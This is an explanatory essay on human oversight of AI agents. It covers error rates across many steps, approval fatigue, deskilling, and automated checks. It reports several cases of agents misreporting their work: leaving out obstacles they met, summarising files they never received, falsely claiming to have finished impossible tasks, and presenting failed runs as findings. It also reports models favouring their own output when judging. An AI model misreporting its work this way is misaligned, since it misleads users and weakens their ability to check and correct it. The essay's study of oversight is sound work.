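The new reviewer and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, use the same underlying model, so they may have the same blind spots. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard this as similar effectiveness. But in a separate test, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code. The two sets of code may have differed in difficulty, so this does not prove that the model overlooks its own mistakes. The test included only problems that people had already identified, so it could not measure how many errors both the people and the model had missed.

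## Checking the work of AI agents

Raters and reviewers usually have the whole answer in front of them, but the user of an AI agent often does not. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person directing each step. It may open dozens of files, write and run programs, and return code or a report with a short summary of what it did. Many users read only the summary, which may leave out the step where the agent made a mistake.

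According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a supervisor would have to follow the model's written reasoning, the tools it chose, the settings it gave them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other agents. An agent produces this faster than anyone can read it. Checking a 200-step task at two minutes per step takes almost seven hours, which may be longer than the person would have needed to do the task.

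### How small errors add up

If an agent makes an error in a share e of its steps, and the errors are independent, the chance that a task of n steps contains no error is

$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-e)^n$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of completing a 10-step task without error but only a 37% chance for a 100-step task. Real errors are not independent, since one wrong assumption can make every later step wrong, and some errors don't affect the result. But even a very reliable agent will often make an error somewhere in a long task.

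The formula also leaves out self-correction. When a program crashes or a test fails, the agent sees the message and can try again. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in total across 100 tasks of 100 steps each, and 80 of them produce a visible sign such as a crash, while the other 20 are silent. If the agent fixes 95% of the visible errors but only 10% of the silent ones, 4 visible and 18 silent errors remain.

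| Errors left per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no self-correction) | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.22% (with self-correction, as in the example) | 98% | 80% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Self-correction more than doubles the share of 100-step tasks that are free of errors, but it also changes which errors are left for a human reviewer to find. A reviewer who catches 90% of visible errors and 10% of silent ones would catch 74 of the original 100 errors, but only about 5 of the 22 that remain after self-correction. The user is still better off, because 17 errors get through instead of 26, but almost all of the 17 are silent, so confirming that the program runs will not expose them.

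### The agent's account of its own work

A user who can't inspect every step will naturally rely on the agent's summary to decide what to check. If the agent reports that a file was missing, the user knows which part of the result to doubt. Reporting a problem like this is in one respect easier for a model than giving a confidence score, because it only has to describe something that happened rather than estimate whether an answer is right.

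Agents do not always report the obstacles they encounter, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models left out such obstacles more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding tool, substantially reduced these omissions. On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary of OpenAI's safety report discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

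OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the problem "blocker deception". An agent may leave out an obstacle without intending to deceive, but the effect on the user is the same. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a news report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, and notes that the headline does not name the model used for comparison. How much a doubling matters also depends on the starting rate. If an agent meets a serious obstacle in 20 of 100 tasks and mentions it in 18, then 2 of the 82 reports that mention no obstacle hide one, or about 2.4%. If it mentions only 16, the figure is 4 of 84, or about 4.8%. In both cases, a user who closely checks only the reports that mention an obstacle will miss all the hidden ones.

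Telling an agent to report obstacles could also make it list trivial ones. A test of whether the instruction helps would therefore need to measure both the share of real obstacles the agent reports and the share of tasks without real obstacles in which it raises a needless concern.

In a more extreme case, the model describes a document it never received. An upload can fail without warning, a scanned page may contain no readable text, or a link may lead to a login page. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by Claude, distinguishes this from an ordinary false statement because a summary also implies that the model has read the file. The essay cites a test in which OpenAI removed the images from questions about them. The model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Progress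 since then has been uneven. In an outside test the essay also cites, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

People who upload a document to avoid reading it are the most likely to believe an invented summary. But the error is easy to catch, because the user can ask for a quotation from a given page and look it up, which takes a minute and no expertise. Hetzscholdt's essay also proposes "ingestion receipts", in which the system reports what it read. If ordinary software counts the pages that reached the model, the receipt does not depend on the model's account.

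### Epoch AI's trial

Some failures appear in an agent's report but look like results. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found one when it tested whether models could do its own work. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the output on the criteria it would use for an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both averaging 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

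In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Nothing was visibly missing from the report, so to catch the error, a reader would have had to open the raw results, notice the blank answers and know that a low limit can cause them.

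Epoch repeated the trial in November with six models, including newer ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched the standard of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the main findings.

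A model can average 82% without passing any task, because it must meet every requirement to pass. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The trial therefore shows that models still fail at the remaining tasks, but it doesn't show that they can do none of Epoch's work.

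Hong and colleagues point out that a person still has to find and fix each mistake in work that scores 65%. The score doesn't show how long this takes. Tidying a cluttered graph may be quick, but a misread experiment may mean starting again.

### Letting a model review itself

Having an agent check its work before returning it could save the user time, but the check may be unreliable. In Epoch's November trial, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that judges its flawed report to be better than a good one is unlikely to revise it.

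More capable models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's bias towards its own output and sometimes increased it. The bias may partly be a preference for the way AI models write. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports an experiment in which Meta AI replaced sections of published computer-science papers with AI-written versions. AI judges preferred the replacements in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When a judge had a standard grading rubric, it gave the AI version the higher score every time. Meta treated the expert originals as the better texts, which is plausible but not certain, because it had only 38 human judgements, 18 of them by researchers rating sections of their own papers.

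These biases affect judgements of quality, so they matter less when the review produces new evidence. An agent that only rereads its report is likely to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, while running its program on fresh data gives it evidence beyond its own opinion of the code. GPT-6 Astra could have reread its pilot study many times without questioning the output limit, but counting the empty answers would have drawn its attention to the limit. A reviewer from a different model family may also help because it is less likely to miss the same errors, though it may share the preference for AI prose.

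### What users check

People seem to check polished work less. The *AI Fluency Index* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined thousands of conversations for signs of careful use. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document, app or piece of code, the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in other conversations. Users were also less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

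The difference is small, and it could have causes other than carelessness. People can test an app by clicking its buttons, which leaves no trace in the conversation, and many apps contain few facts to check. Anthropic also did not assign people to receive polished or rough output. Still, the result agrees with the experiments in which longer explanations raised readers' confidence without improving their judgement. Like a long explanation, a polished layout is poor evidence that a report is correct, because an agent can format a wrong report just as neatly.

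Agents also ask for approval while they work, for example before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The 93% rate alone does not prove that this is happening, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were harmful.

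In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, in which case the figures would overstate how much users' trust grew with experience.

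This is better oversight if people interrupt when something is going wrong, but the published rates do not show whether they do. An interruption may correct a mistake or just add a requirement the user forgot. Fewer approvals could be an improvement if users had been giving them without checking and now spend that time reviewing the results.

Experienced programmers take shortcuts when they review an agent's code. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, small automatic checks of separate parts of a program. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or wrote the code and its tests from the same misunderstanding. The developers also grew distant from the code they had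 to review, so even simple problems became hard to find and fix.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which 47 people did programming tasks that involved security. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant was far weaker than today's agents, which probably make fewer such errors. But a security hole is a good example of a silent error, because the program works normally until someone attacks it.

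### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now build and use agents makes human supervision worse over time. Users have to pursue their own goals while also acting as safety inspectors, approving steps and foreseeing consequences. Because most steps are routine, they fall into fast, automatic judgement and find it hard to switch to careful analysis when an unusual step arrives. Supervising also erodes their own skills, which Bainbridge observed in operators of automated systems in 1983.

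The evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI varies in strength. Mitchell and colleagues mention early research that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but using less effort during a task does not show that someone has lost the ability to do it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested for lost skill more directly in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill may have contributed to the fall.

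People who start with AI may never learn to check its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a reviewer of an agent's work needs most. The quiz came soon after a short task, so the study doesn't show the effect of months of use.

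Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains a model on users' approvals, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, tired users who approve anything that reads well will reward confident, simplified summaries, which then make careful review less likely. The full loop is a prediction, and they give no observed case of it.

Some of their proposals are for developers and others are for employers. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's, limit what an agent may do without permission, and group related actions so that a person can judge them together. At risky moments, the software could prompt reviewers to state the assumption behind an approval. Employers could schedule breaks and rotate reviewers, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding people for sheer volume of output. They should also keep the approval of work independent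 of anyone who benefits from it.

Some of the proposals measure the reviewers. An employer could watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors. The paper suggests that a missed error could trigger a break or retraining. But a reviewer who normally catches half of all errors will miss any one of them half the time, so a single miss is weak evidence of fatigue. Even with 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Reviews may also get faster with practice. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to score well on the measure.

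One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper argues that the two differ because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic's figures suggest that people are already adapting by authorising actions less often and interrupting more often.

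### Tests, logs and actions that can be undone

A more practical objection is that nobody needs to read an agent's work line by line. Tests can check whether the result does what it should, logs can record what the agent did, and reversible actions limit the damage when something goes wrong. Mathematicians already let software check every step of a formal proof and read only the statement themselves. On this view, software should approve each command instead of a person.

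Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, a reviewer catches half of those, and each review takes a minute. If a harmful action takes 300 minutes to repair, a review saves an average of 1.5 minutes of repair time, more than the minute it takes. If the user can restore the earlier version in 10 minutes, a review saves an average of only 3 seconds. An agent that asks permission only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or publishing private data, will ask far less often, and the user has more reason to read each request.

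Being able to undo an action only helps if someone notices that it was wrong. A deleted file is easy to restore from a backup the same day, but harder to restore after the backup has expired. If a colleague has already based a decision on a false figure, restoring the old spreadsheet does not reverse the decision.

Logs have a similar weakness, since a complete record of 200 steps is no shorter than the work. They become useful when software searches them for something specific, such as failed commands or missing files that the agent's summary leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues propose such audits. They would also give agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether the agents report the problem.

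So the two sides agree about many of the tools. Mitchell and colleagues reply that tools are necessary but not sufficient, because people seldom engage with every explanation, explanations can be wrong, and no interface makes up for an exhausted or unqualified reviewer. This reply is strongest against tools that give people more to read, and weaker against automated tests, which work just as well when the reviewer is tired.

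But someone has to decide what to test. A rule that every run must return an answer would have stopped GPT-6 Astra's pilot study without anyone reading the code. To write that rule in advance, a person would have needed to know that a low output limit can produce blank answers, and people usually learn this kind of thing by running experiments themselves.
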